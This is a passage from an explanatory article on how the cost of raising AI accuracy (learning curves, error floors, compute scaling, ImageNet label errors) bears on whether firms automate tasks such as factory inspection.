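# The cost of higher AI accuracy and the decision to automate a task

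## What does it mean to pay for a more accurate AI system?

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of its decisions that are right. On a narrow task, such as spotting faulty parts on a production line, a developer can usually raise that share by collecting more labelled examples, using more computation in training and choosing a larger model. This costs money, and the last few errors tend to cost the most to remove. Some economists now use this rising cost to predict which work firms will automate, as in two models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a firm would replace workers with a system exactly as accurate as they are. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let the firm choose a lower accuracy and keep people for the rest of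 the work.

A factory that makes metal parts might use a computer vision system (software that classifies images) for the inspections that people do today. A camera would photograph each part as it leaves the line, and the system would label it sound or defective. The factory's managers want to know how accurate the system has to be and what that would cost.

### Accuracy, error and the required standard

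Li and colleagues treat a task as a set of separate decisions, each with a fixed list of possible answers. The camera system makes one decision per part, with two possible answers. A truck driver's vehicle check involves as many as 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether there is enough oil, while a zoologist identifying an animal makes a single decision among up to 500 species. The more decisions a task contains, the more reliable each has to be. If the driver's whole check may go wrong 5% of the time, and mistakes on different items are independent, then each of the 20 items may go wrong only about 0.25% of the time.

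The error rate, the share of decisions a system gets wrong (one minus its accuracy), is usually a better number to look at than accuracy. A camera system that inspects parts with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 mistakes per million parts, while one with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000. Accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the number of mistakes falls by 90%. Mistakes also fall by 90% when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, a gain of 9 points, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, a gain of 0.09 points.

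Manufacturers often avoid the problem by counting faults directly. The carpet factory in *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) started from about 20,000 defects per million opportunities, a measure of the faults that slip past inspection. The ideal in Six Sigma, a widely used quality-management method, is 3.4. Reaching it would raise the share of opportunities free of such faults from 98% to 99.99966%, a gain of about two percentage points that requires cutting the faults almost six-thousandfold.

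The required accuracy is the level at which a system's output is acceptable without a person finishing it. Both MIT models base this level on the people who do the work now. Svanberg and colleagues set it at the minimum a worker must reach to count as fit for the job, and surveyed people familiar with each task to find it. Li and colleagues asked for the typical error rate of employees who do the task. These standards differ slightly, since a typical worker presumably does better than one who barely meets the minimum.

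A single accuracy figure can also mislead when defects are rare. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment, similar to the example here, at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers sorted 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 showed a defect. A system that passed every board would have been 86% accurate and caught no defects. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound boards passed and the share of defective boards caught. Working alone, their AI system reached 95.6% balanced accuracy and caught 92.9% of the defects. That works out to 26 of the 28 defective boards caught and 169 of the 172 sound boards passed, or 97.5% plain accuracy. A buyer needs to know which of these three measures a seller is quoting.

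In this factory, a missed defect was also worse than a false alarm. The system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score below 90 as a defect. Raising that cutoff would catch more defects at no development cost, but it would also reject more good boards. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the firm generally has to pay for a better system.

### Using a pre-trained model as it is, or adapting it

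Most firms would build such a system from a pre-trained model, which a developer has already trained on a broad range of data. The factory can use the model as it is, giving it a photograph and asking whether the part is defective. Or it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of this one task.

As-is accuracy on industrial inspection is still below that of a skilled person, at least for the models researchers have tested. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on MMAD, a benchmark of questions about product images in which the model also sees a picture of a faultless specimen. On telling sound products from defective ones, human experts scored 95.2%, ordinary people 86.9%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 70.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore made about three and a half times as many mistakes as the experts,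 and GPT-5.5 about six times as many. Neither is among the newest models of late 2026, and as-is accuracy is rising. *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 averaged 89.3% and 82.3% on inspection questions about two collections of product images, compared with 78.8% and 73.4% for Gemini 2.5.

Fine-tuning can raise accuracy, though sometimes by less than one would hope. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AD-Copilot*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images and text, for industrial inspection on more than 620,000 specially prepared samples. The training took about 2,400 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, on the chips that do most AI calculation. Average accuracy across the seven kinds of question in MMAD rose from 72.2% to 82.3%. Part of that gain came from an added module for comparing two images; the same training without it reached 80.5%. On the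 question the factory cares about most, whether an item is sound or defective, accuracy rose only from 71.1% to 74.0%, which means about a tenth fewer mistakes.

This test is harder than the factory's task. Jiang and colleagues wanted a model that could inspect products it had never seen, so they kept the benchmark's product categories out of the training data. A factory can fine-tune on photographs of its own parts, taken by its own camera under its own lights. The Siemens system, trained on a separate set of product images, shows that a specialised system can do well, but its 95.6% can't be compared directly with the MMAD scores because it comes from different images and a different measure.

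### What the firm can buy more of

In the model of Li and colleagues, a firm that fine-tunes has three ways to push accuracy up.

The factory can buy more labelled examples, each a photograph of a part with the correct verdict. People have to supply the verdicts, and they disagree about faint scratches, so Li and colleagues assume that eight people judge each image.

It can pay for more training steps. In each step, the training software compares the model's answers on some of the examples with the correct labels, then adjusts the model slightly to bring its answers closer to those labels. The software can reuse the same photographs, so more steps don't necessarily require more photographs.

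Or it can choose a larger model, meaning one with more parameters, the adjustable values that training changes. A larger model can pick up finer distinctions, but each training step takes more calculation. Training compute, the total amount of calculation, grows in proportion to model size multiplied by the number of steps, so a model twice as large, trained for twice as many steps, needs four times the compute.

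Extra examples, steps and parameters all bring diminishing returns, so each further cut in the error rate tends to cost more than the one before.

### Which bills come when

Someone also paid to train the general model in the first place. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the MIT group, separates that cost from the cost of customising the model for a particular workplace. The developer bears the first and spreads it over all its customers. The second falls on the factory, or on a supplier who builds the system for it. Li and colleagues write this second cost as a sum, which in simplified form is:

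Cost = F + (d × D) + (t × M × T) + (i × M × Y)

F is the engineering cost, D the number of labelled examples, M the model size, T the number of training steps and Y the number of decisions the system makes. The lowercase letters are prices. The last term is the cost of inference, which means running the finished model to get answers.

| Bill | When the firm pays | Does it rise with accuracy? | Does it rise with volume? |
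|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Before use | Not in the MIT models | No |
| Labelled data | Before use | Yes | No |
| Training | Before use | Yes | No |
| Inference | At each use | Yes, if accuracy comes from a larger model | Yes |
| Upkeep by engineers | Every year | Not in the MIT models | No |
| Retraining, with fresh data | At intervals | Yes | No |

If the factory gets its extra accuracy from a larger model, it pays more for training and then slightly more for every part the camera checks. Svanberg and colleagues assumed one model size for every task, so their running costs depend only on the amount of work, not on model size.

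Retraining is an expense that is easy to leave out of a budget. A system's accuracy can fall after installation because new images no longer resemble the training photographs, a problem engineers call data drift. For example, a new supplier's steel may have a duller finish, or someone may replace the lamps over the production line. The firm then has to collect new examples and train the system again. Svanberg and colleagues assume one retraining a year in their main case, and Li and colleagues assume six. The higher the accuracy the firm wants to maintain, the more each retraining costs.

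Fixed costs weigh most heavily on small users. If the factory spends $1 million before the system sorts its first part, that works out to a dollar per part over a million parts, but only a cent per part over 100 million.

A firm that can use a pre-trained model as it is avoids much of the cost of data and training. Svanberg and colleagues describe a "bare-bones" case, in which an existing model already fits the task, or comes close enough that the firm can adapt it with data and hardware it already has. In their calculation, the firm then pays only for a small engineering team. In practice, a firm that rents the model from a provider also pays for each use. If the model is less accurate than the task requires, the firm has to pay for data and training after all.

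### A finer measure than right or wrong

Accuracy measures only whether an answer was right. Most classification models assign a probability to each possible answer, and cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct one, so a lower loss is better.

Suppose a part is defective, and one model gives a 90% chance of a defect while another gives 60%. Both label the part defective, so they score the same on accuracy, but their losses differ. The loss on a single decision is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.11 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two answers gets 0.69. One that gives the defect only a 1% chance gets 4.61, because the loss rises steeply when a model is confident and wrong. The loss for the whole system is the average over many parts.

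Loss usually falls as accuracy rises, though the relationship isn't exact. Li and colleagues mainly use loss because they treat it as a measure of the uncertainty left for a person to resolve. For example, an inspector has more left to decide when a part is marked "60% likely defective" than when it is marked "90% likely defective".

### People, AI or both

The factory can leave the inspection to people, split it between people and the system, which is partial automation, or let the system do all of it if it reaches the required accuracy. Even then, the system covers only the part of the job a camera can do. For example, a driver checking a truck also listens to the engine, which a vision system can't do.

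Having a worker share a task with an AI can make the results better or worse than the AI's alone, depending on what the worker is shown. In the Siemens experiment, workers looked at every board with the AI's quality score on the screen. Those who saw only the score reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, well below the 95.6% of the system on its own, partly because they overruled it when it was right. Those who also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the suspicious area, reached 96.3%, slightly above the system alone. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether either arrangement saved time.

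The surer way to save labour is to have the system settle the clear cases alone and send the doubtful ones to an inspector. Say the factory makes 10 million parts a year and an inspector needs five seconds for each, roughly the pace at Siemens. That is about 13,900 hours of work, or $417,000 a year at $30 an hour. If a modest system can settle four parts in five to the required standard, the wage bill falls to about $83,000. A better system that needs no inspectors would save the remaining $83,000, so it is worth having only if the extra accuracy costs less than that a year. A factory with a tenth of the volume would pay its inspectors about $42,000 a year without automation, and may find neither system worth building. A large firm might therefore fully automate a task that a small one leaves to its workers, as Brookings points out.

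## Why would each further cut in error cost more than the last?

Researchers often train the same kind of model several times, each time on more data, and plot the error rate against the number of examples. This plot is a learning curve. Many learning curves come close to a power law:

error = A × D^(−a)

D is the number of labelled examples, while the coefficient A and the exponent a are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. A buyer wants to know how many examples a given error rate takes, which means turning the formula round:

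D = (A / error)^(1/a)

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. That is 4 times as much if a is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.25, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1.

Suppose the metal-parts factory gets its camera system down to 8% error with 1,000 labelled photographs, and the exponent is 0.5. It then needs 4,000 photographs for 4%, 16,000 for 2% and 64,000 for 1%. Going from 8% to 4% takes 750 extra photographs per percentage point, while going from 2% to 1% takes 48,000.

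If sharper photographs halve A, the factory needs only a quarter as many of them to reach any given error rate, but halving the error rate again still takes four times as many as it already has. Only a higher exponent would reduce that factor of four. The same algebra works with training compute or model size in place of D, each with its own exponent.

### Error floors

The simple power law implies that enough data can bring the error as close to zero as anyone likes. Most real tasks have an error floor, E, which no amount of data removes:

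error = E + A × D^(−a)

D = (A / (error − E))^(1/a)

The amount of data needed now depends on how far the target error rate is above the floor. If the factory's error floor is 1% and it again starts from 8% error with 1,000 photographs, it needs about 5,400 photographs to reach 4%, 49,000 to reach 2% and 4.9 million to reach 1.1%, and it cannot reach 1% with any number.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) point out in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that noise in the data is one source of error floors. If a speck of dust and a shallow pit look identical to the camera, the system will always misjudge some parts. Viering and Loog (2021) report in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field, that a power law with a floor often fits measured curves well, and they think the floor is necessary for any challenging real task.

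The choice of method can raise the error floor. Viering and Loog give an example where each item has a single measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that equals its chance of belonging to one of two classes. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has an error of about 34.4% after ten examples. Millions more examples would only lower it to 33.3%. The best possible rule, which always picks the likelier class, is wrong 25% of the time. So 25 points of this floor come from the task and about 8 from the method.

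Firms deciding whether to automate a task usually base the accuracy they require on what their workers achieve. If the inspectors' error rate is below the system's minimum error rate, more photographs won't close the gap. The factory would need a different model or a better camera.

### Why error falls slowly

Part of the explanation is sampling error. When an average is estimated from a random sample, the typical mistake shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the sample. Models estimate their parameters from samples too. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) notes that when a model has a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, its error typically shrinks as 1/√D or 1/D, where D is the amount of data, depending on whether one measures the mistake or its square. These rates correspond to exponents of 0.5 and 1. The exponents that researchers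 find for large neural networks are usually below 0.5, so sampling error can't fully explain them.

Rare cases could account for the smaller exponents. In Hutter's deliberately simple model, there are infinitely many kinds of case, and a program memorises the right answer for each kind it meets. It goes wrong only on kinds that never appeared in training. If kind i turns up with probability p_i, the expected error after D examples is:

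error = sum over all i of p_i × (1 − p_i)^D

Each term is the chance that the next case is of kind i, multiplied by the chance that none of the D training examples was. Hutter shows that if the frequency of the i-th most common kind falls in proportion to i^(−(1+s)), as word frequencies in text roughly do, the error falls as a power law in D with exponent s/(1+s). The exponent is 0.5 when s = 1 and 0.1 when s = 1/9, which means a much longer tail of rare kinds.

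In the factory, the first few hundred photographs would cover ordinary scratches and dents, and most later ones would show more of the same. If a casting flaw affects one part in 50,000, the factory would need about 50,000 random photographs for each example of it. A real image classifier does better than Hutter's program because it can recognise a new scratch that resembles old ones. The factory can also search for rare flaws instead of photographing parts at random. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that choosing examples well can make error fall faster than a power law, both in theory and in practice.

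Sharma and Kaplan offer a geometric explanation. They suppose that a neural network reduces its inputs to the k features that matter for the task, divides the space of those features into small regions, and fits a linear approximation to the right answer in each one. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^k times as many regions, and so about 2^k times the parameters. It also cuts the deviation within each region to a quarter, and the squared deviation to a sixteenth. The loss therefore falls with model size as a power law with exponent 4/k. Halving the loss takes 4 times the parameters with 8 features and about 1,000 times with 40.

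*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to data. As the training set grows, the distance from a new case to the nearest training example shrinks more slowly when there are more features.

The geometric theory worked well on artificial tasks where Sharma and Kaplan could set the number of features, but less well on language. The exponent of 0.076 from earlier work on language models implies about 53 dimensions, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because a task with simple structure can be easier than its dimension suggests, but it makes dimension alone a poor guide to cost. Bahri and colleagues also found no clear match on standard image collections.

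They also found that merging image categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while switching to different images or adding noise changed it substantially. The factory's error curve may therefore not become much steeper if the system only labels items as sound or defective instead of naming the defect. Steadier lighting seems more likely to steepen it.

### Can a firm buy a better exponent?

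Researchers disagree about whether exponents depend on the data. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the exponent for two collections of text without fitting it to any learning curve. Their calculation starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model can learn a weak relationship only if it stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of text, so more text lets the model use words further back. The exponent then depends on how quickly the relationships fade with distance and how much the earlier words help predict the next one. When the team trained small language models on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, the measured exponents closely matched the calculated ones.

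Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the design of today's language models fixes the exponents, regardless of the training text. They put the exponents at one third for data, one third for model size and one sixth for training compute. Halving the part of the loss above the floor would then take 8 times the data and a model 8 times as large, which requires 64 times the compute. If they are right, better data and better design lower the coefficient but do not change the exponents. Theirs is a position paper, and they say the hypothesis needs more verification. Estimates of the exponent differ even on the same data. For Chinchilla, a family of language models, the original researchers reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later replication found 0.37. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 12 times the data if the exponent is 0.28 and 6.5 times if it is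 0.37.

Neither result settles the question for a camera system, because both concern language models trained from scratch. Even for language, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats the popular view that power laws in the data cause power laws in the loss as unproven. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form itself may partly result from how researchers fit their curves. A firm will therefore have to measure the exponent for its own system.

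### The fourth-power argument

Training compute adds to the cost of data. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated training compute from the combined growth of data and model size.

Thompson and colleagues start from the observation that neural networks often do best with more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, a leading image classifier of the time, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so if the two have to grow in step, compute grows as the square of the data. Thompson and colleagues then account for sampling error. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared mistake) falls at best as 1/√D, where D is the number of training examples. Halving it therefore takes at least four times the data,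 four times the parameters and 16 times the compute. If performance is defined as one divided by this error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

Thompson and colleagues call their fourth-power estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends heavily on the measure of error. Halving the root mean squared error cuts the mean squared error to a quarter, so compute that grows as the fourth power of performance by the first measure grows only as the square by the second. In a revised version of the paper, Thompson and colleagues extend the fourth power to other measures, including cross-entropy loss. Hutter finds that this loss approaches its floor at the faster rate of 1/D, where D is the number of training examples, but only when examples far outnumber parameters. Thompson and colleagues consider the opposite case.

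The assumption that the model must grow along with the data is reasonable for a developer training a large general model. In Liu and Gore's analysis, the two also grow together when the developer allocates compute optimally. With their exponent of one third instead of one half, the fourth power becomes a sixth. But a factory that fine-tunes a pre-trained model of fixed size needs about four times the compute for four times as many photographs, so halving the root mean squared error multiplies the compute by 4, not 16.

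Thompson and colleagues describe the fourth power as a lower bound, and costs on image benchmarks have risen much faster. They trace the expense to flexibility, which they illustrate with a simulation. Only 10 of 1,000 measurements affect the right answer, and the modeller may or may not know which. A model restricted to the correct ten reaches a certain accuracy with 15 observations. One that uses all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations to do as well, and adding a penalty for using too many measurements reduces that to 175. The penalty saves a lot of data but much less compute, because the software still has to process all 1,000 measurements. If an expert picks only nine of the right ten, the model improves quickly at first, but its error then stops falling. Neural networks resemble the model with the penalty in that they are costly to train but don't depend on someone knowing in advance what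 matters.

### Three possible rates

A lower bound based on sampling error can't hold for every task, because on some tasks the error rate falls far faster than 1/√D. Older theory gave guarantees for the worst possible source of data and let that source change with the sample size. But a factory that photographs its one production line has the same source however many photographs it takes. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that, for a fixed source and a set of candidate rules that includes one with practically no errors, the best guaranteed rate at which error falls is always one of three.

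Error can fall exponentially with the number of examples when the list of candidate rules is finite. Suppose engineers are choosing among 1,000 rules for spotting a defective part, where one rule is perfect and each of the others misjudges at least 5% of parts. The probability that a given imperfect rule makes no mistakes on D random examples is at most 0.95^D. The chance that any imperfect rule has made no mistakes is therefore at most 3.5% after 200 examples and 0.02% after 300.

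Error can also fall in proportion to 1/D. Suppose a part is defective if it is longer than some unknown limit. After measuring D parts, the engineers know that the limit lies between the longest sound part and the shortest defective one. On average, about two in every D new parts will fall into that gap. The engineers can misclassify only those parts, so doubling the data halves the error.

If the right rule could be anything at all, more data still brings the error towards zero, but the error can fall arbitrarily slowly. Hutter's model is an example, because one can always imagine a longer tail of rare cases.

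*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) finds a similar three-way division for tasks with more than two possible answers. The possible rates change somewhat when noise means that even the best candidate rule makes mistakes. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) finds four possible rates at which error can fall toward the best rule's error: exponential, nearly exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√D, and arbitrarily slow. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) finds all but the nearly exponential rate for the common approach of picking whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

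For a firm setting a budget, these theorems mainly show that learning doesn't always have to follow a steep power law. They don't give the price of higher accuracy, because an exponential curve can have such a small constant that it looks flat over any amount of data the firm could afford, and because the theorems describe the best possible learning method, which a neural network may not be.

Some measured curves look exponential. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 121 datasets. One of the standard formulas fitted well in 86 cases. The best fit was an exponential with a floor in 64 of those cases and a power law with a floor in 13. The study tested each formula only on the points used to fit it, so the results show little about how well the formulas predict new points. For large neural networks the evidence favours power laws, sometimes over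 several orders of magnitude of data, but researchers have seldom tested the alternatives. Viering and Loog conclude only that the power law is a good candidate.

### Curves that rise, stall or drop

Some learning curves don't fall smoothly. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained about two dozen standard learning methods on varying amounts of data from 72 datasets. They found that 14% of the curves were significantly irregular. In 11%, the error rose at some point as the data grew, and 10% broke the pattern of diminishing returns (some did both).

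A few methods caused most of the irregularities. The error of linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical classifier, often peaks when the number of examples is about equal to the number of measurements per example. Ensembles of decision trees were irregular only 2% to 3% of the time. A basic neural network was irregular 28% of the time, but putting its inputs on a standard scale largely fixed this. Yan and colleagues used only tables of data and methods with default settings. They didn't test image models or check whether tuning would remove the irregularities.

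A bump in the curve doesn't make high accuracy cheaper than low accuracy. If 20,000 photographs give a worse system than 10,000, the factory can train on 10,000. But it loses the ability to plan. Yan and colleagues found that when power-law formulas were fitted to irregular curves, the typical squared errors were more than ten times as large as for regular ones. A manager who extends the curve from a small pilot could order far too many photographs, or too few.

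Sudden drops in error are a more serious exception, because the next cut can then cost less than the last. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data in which small patterns combine into larger ones over several layers. Image-recognition networks trained on such data show an S-shaped curve, with error hardly falling until the network has enough examples to learn the patterns, then falling quickly. A firm that stopped on the flat stretch could do so just before further cuts became cheaper.

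### Rising costs and steep costs

Apart from such drops, every curve in this section gives a convex cost, meaning one that rises by more with each equal step in accuracy. This is true even of exponential learning. If error = B × e^(−cD), where B and c are constants, then:

D = (1/c) × ln(B / error)

If error falls exponentially as examples are added, each halving takes the same number of extra examples but removes fewer percentage points than the last. Cutting the error from 2% to 1% then takes 6.6 times as many extra examples as cutting it from 10% to 9%. If error instead follows a power law, the ratio is about 320 for an exponent of 0.5 and about 18,000 for an exponent of 0.25. A firm that knows only that costs are convex can therefore predict very little about what it will pay.

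The table shows how many photographs the factory would need in total if the first 1,000 had brought the system's error down to 8%. The exponential row is based on an assumed starting error of 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

| How error falls | For 4% error | For 2% error | For 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1,380 | 1,760 | 2,130 |
| As 1/D | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
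| Same, with a 1% floor | 5,400 | 49,000 | Out of reach |
| Power law, exponent 0.25 | 16,000 | 256,000 | 4.1 million |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1.1 trillion |

Suppose a labelled photograph costs a dollar, and cutting error from 2% to 1% would let the factory do without its remaining inspectors, who cost $83,000 a year. The extra photographs would cost about $380 if error falls exponentially, $4,000 if it falls as 1/D, and $48,000 with an exponent of 0.5. In all three cases the factory would earn the money back within a year. With an exponent of 0.25, the photographs would cost $3.8 million, about 46 years of the inspectors' wages, so the factory would keep the inspectors.

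## How steeply have costs risen in practice?

Researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared tests with known answers, and the results provide a public record of how much compute it has taken to reduce error. Thompson and colleagues used that record to check their fourth-power lower bound. In image classification, they found that compute grew with roughly the ninth power of performance (measured as one divided by the error rate), so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. They raised that estimate to more than 5,000 times when they revised the paper in 2022.

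### How the study measured compute and error

The 2020 version draws on 1,058 papers in five fields: image classification, object detection (finding and boxing each object in a picture), question answering, named-entity recognition (tagging the people, places and organisations in a text) and machine translation. Thompson and colleagues searched an online archive of preprints for each benchmark, read the papers manually, and noted each system's error, the calculations it needed, and the chips and hours its developers used. If a paper named a chip but not its speed, they looked the speed up.

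Most papers gave too little detail to be useful. The best data came from ImageNet, a test in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, but even there only 62 of 166 models had figures on the amount of computation.

Thompson and colleagues measured compute in two ways. For the ninth-power result, they counted the calculations a model makes in one pass through the network, which is only a stand-in for training compute. They also estimated the hardware burden, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the training time. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute. The slope for ImageNet was −0.11, so a model with ten times the compute had about 22% less error. The uncertainty range for the power ran from 7 to almost 14, so halving the error could take from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute.

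For the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues gathered 1,527 papers and counted the calculations performed throughout training. From 80 ImageNet models, they estimated a power of about 12.5, with 1,500 to 17,500 times as much compute needed to halve the error. Few papers in the other fields reported calculations, so the comparison across fields relies on hardware burden.

| Field and benchmark | Power, 2020 version | Power, 2022 version | Compute to halve the error, 2022 version |
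|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 14 | 10.8 | 1,800 times |
| Object detection (MS COCO) | About 50 | 16 | 66,000 times |
| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | 7.7 | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
| Named-entity recognition (CoNLL 2003) | About 50 | 37 | 160 billion times |
| English–French translation (WMT 2014) | About 50 | No reliable estimate | – |

Every estimated exponent is far above four, but the estimates are too unstable to use for budgeting. The exponent for object detection fell from about 50 to 16 in two years. The 2022 estimates for question answering and named-entity recognition are each based on 12 models, and the range for named-entity recognition is 20 to 200.

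The slopes also combine the cost of lower error at a given date with the fall in that cost over time. Newer systems use more compute, but some of the drop in error comes from better methods. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their 2022 calculation for ImageNet, they found that three years of better methods reduced error about as much as ten times the compute. The power for compute alone then rose from about 12 to 15.5. Halving the error without waiting for better methods would therefore have taken about 46,000 times the compute.

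### The projections

In 2020 the lowest error rate on ImageNet was about 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues extended their fitted line and estimated that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. Reaching 1% would cost about $10^20, far more than the world economy produces in a year.

Thompson and colleagues also tried an exponential formula, in which removing each percentage point of error multiplies the compute by the same factor. It fitted the existing data about as well, but under it, reaching 5% error would cost $10^19, a hundred million times the earlier estimate. They didn't expect anyone to pay such sums, and used the projections to show how much more efficient hardware and methods would have to become.

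The 100,000-fold figure is less reliable than it looks. It matches the 14th power from the hardware data, since (11.5 / 5)^14 is about 116,000, and that power came from only 13 ImageNet models. The ninth power, from the same paper's larger set of ImageNet models, would give about 1,800. By the 2022 version, the best error had fallen to 9.0% and the hardware power to 10.8. Thompson and colleagues then projected that reaching 5% would take only 567 times more compute and cost about $1 billion, a hundredth of the cost projected two years earlier.

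Some of the targets made little sense as error rates. For translation, the 2020 version defines error as one minus the BLEU score, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. The best system at the time had an error of 54.4%, and the projection goes down to 10%. Good translators often word the same sentence differently, so 10% may be unreachable however much is spent.

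### What happened on ImageNet

In the magazine article *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) also extended the trend in error over time, which pointed to an error rate of 5% by 2025. The error rate did not fall that far by then, at least on the test's original labels.

| Year | System | ImageNet error | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | About 40% | 2 GPUs for 5–6 days |
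| 2019 | NoisyStudent | 11.6% | About 1,000 TPUs for 6 days |
| 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 9.8% | 2,048 TPU cores for 11 days |
| 2022 | CoCa | 9.0% | 2,048 TPUs for about 5 days |

Training CoCa (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) would have cost about $800,000 at the 2022 list price of $3.22 per chip-hour for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. That excludes staff, failed experiments and the billions of training images. Going by the chips' peak speeds, CoCa used about four times as much hardware capacity as NoisyStudent. For the same fall in error, the 14th power would have implied about 35 times as much, and the ninth power about 10 times. Better methods and more data presumably explain the difference.

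Since then the record has hardly moved. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports a 0.1 percentage point improvement on the previous best, using a new procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) still ranked CoCa first in May 2026. *StableTTA* (2026) reports about 96% accuracy for several models with a method that makes adjustments at test time. But the method also raises AlexNet from 56.5% to 89.3%, a jump so large that the scores probably aren't comparable with ordinary ones.

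### Wrong labels

Errors in ImageNet's labels explain part of the standstill. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images that researchers use for testing. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had more than one valid label. Earlier estimates of the error rate vary, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites one of about 20%.

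If Volkov and colleagues are right, a system that never made a mistake would score at most about 88% against the old labels. The best systems score 91%, so they must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. They can do this because their training images come from the same collection and have some of the same labeling errors. For example, if the collection often labels one species of snake as another, a model can learn to do the same.

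EVA-02, one of the strongest image classifiers, shows how much the labels matter. Its error was 3.1% on images where annotators confirmed the original label as the only valid one. Those images are probably easier than average, so this figure somewhat understates its error. Across all images with a valid label, its error was 8.6%, even when scored against the new labels. About two thirds of those mistakes were on images whose old label was wrong, which make up less than a tenth of the set. Some of those images are hard to identify, and on others the model may have learned the old mistake.

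Label errors can be more common in collections of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, though a single annotator supplied part of the evidence.

Wrong labels make accuracy look more expensive than it is. If they add 4 points to every system's measured error, a developer who halves the real error from 6% to 3% will see the measured error fall only from 10% to 7%. A power law fitted without a floor for this added error understates the benefit of more compute, and the distortion grows as systems improve. The metal-parts factory would have the same problem if its inspectors had mislabelled 2% of the test photographs, because it couldn't reliably tell a system with 1% error from one with 2%. Before paying for more accuracy, it should have several people check the test labels.

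### Published systems or controlled experiments?

Soon after the 2020 version appeared, a critic objected online that Thompson and colleagues had used scattered published results and ignored controlled experiments that scale up a single design. Published systems differ in their data, design and purpose as well as in compute, yet the analysis fits the same line to a model built to run on a phone and one built to break a record. The compute figures are also rough, and random errors in them flatten the fitted line. A flatter line implies a higher power, so these errors alone could exaggerate the cost.

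Controlled experiments from before 2020 gave much lower figures. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on growing portions of the same data in image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. In each field, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to change its exponent.

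For ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.31, so halving the error takes about nine times the data. They found that the best model size grows more slowly than the data. If each image passes through training the same number of times, compute therefore grows by less than the square of the increase in data, or at most about 90 times. The figure in the 2022 version of the literature study is 5,000 times.

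Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the amount of data and the model size together. Leaving aside models so poor that they are close to guessing, their formula is:

error = a × D^(−α) + b × M^(−β) + c

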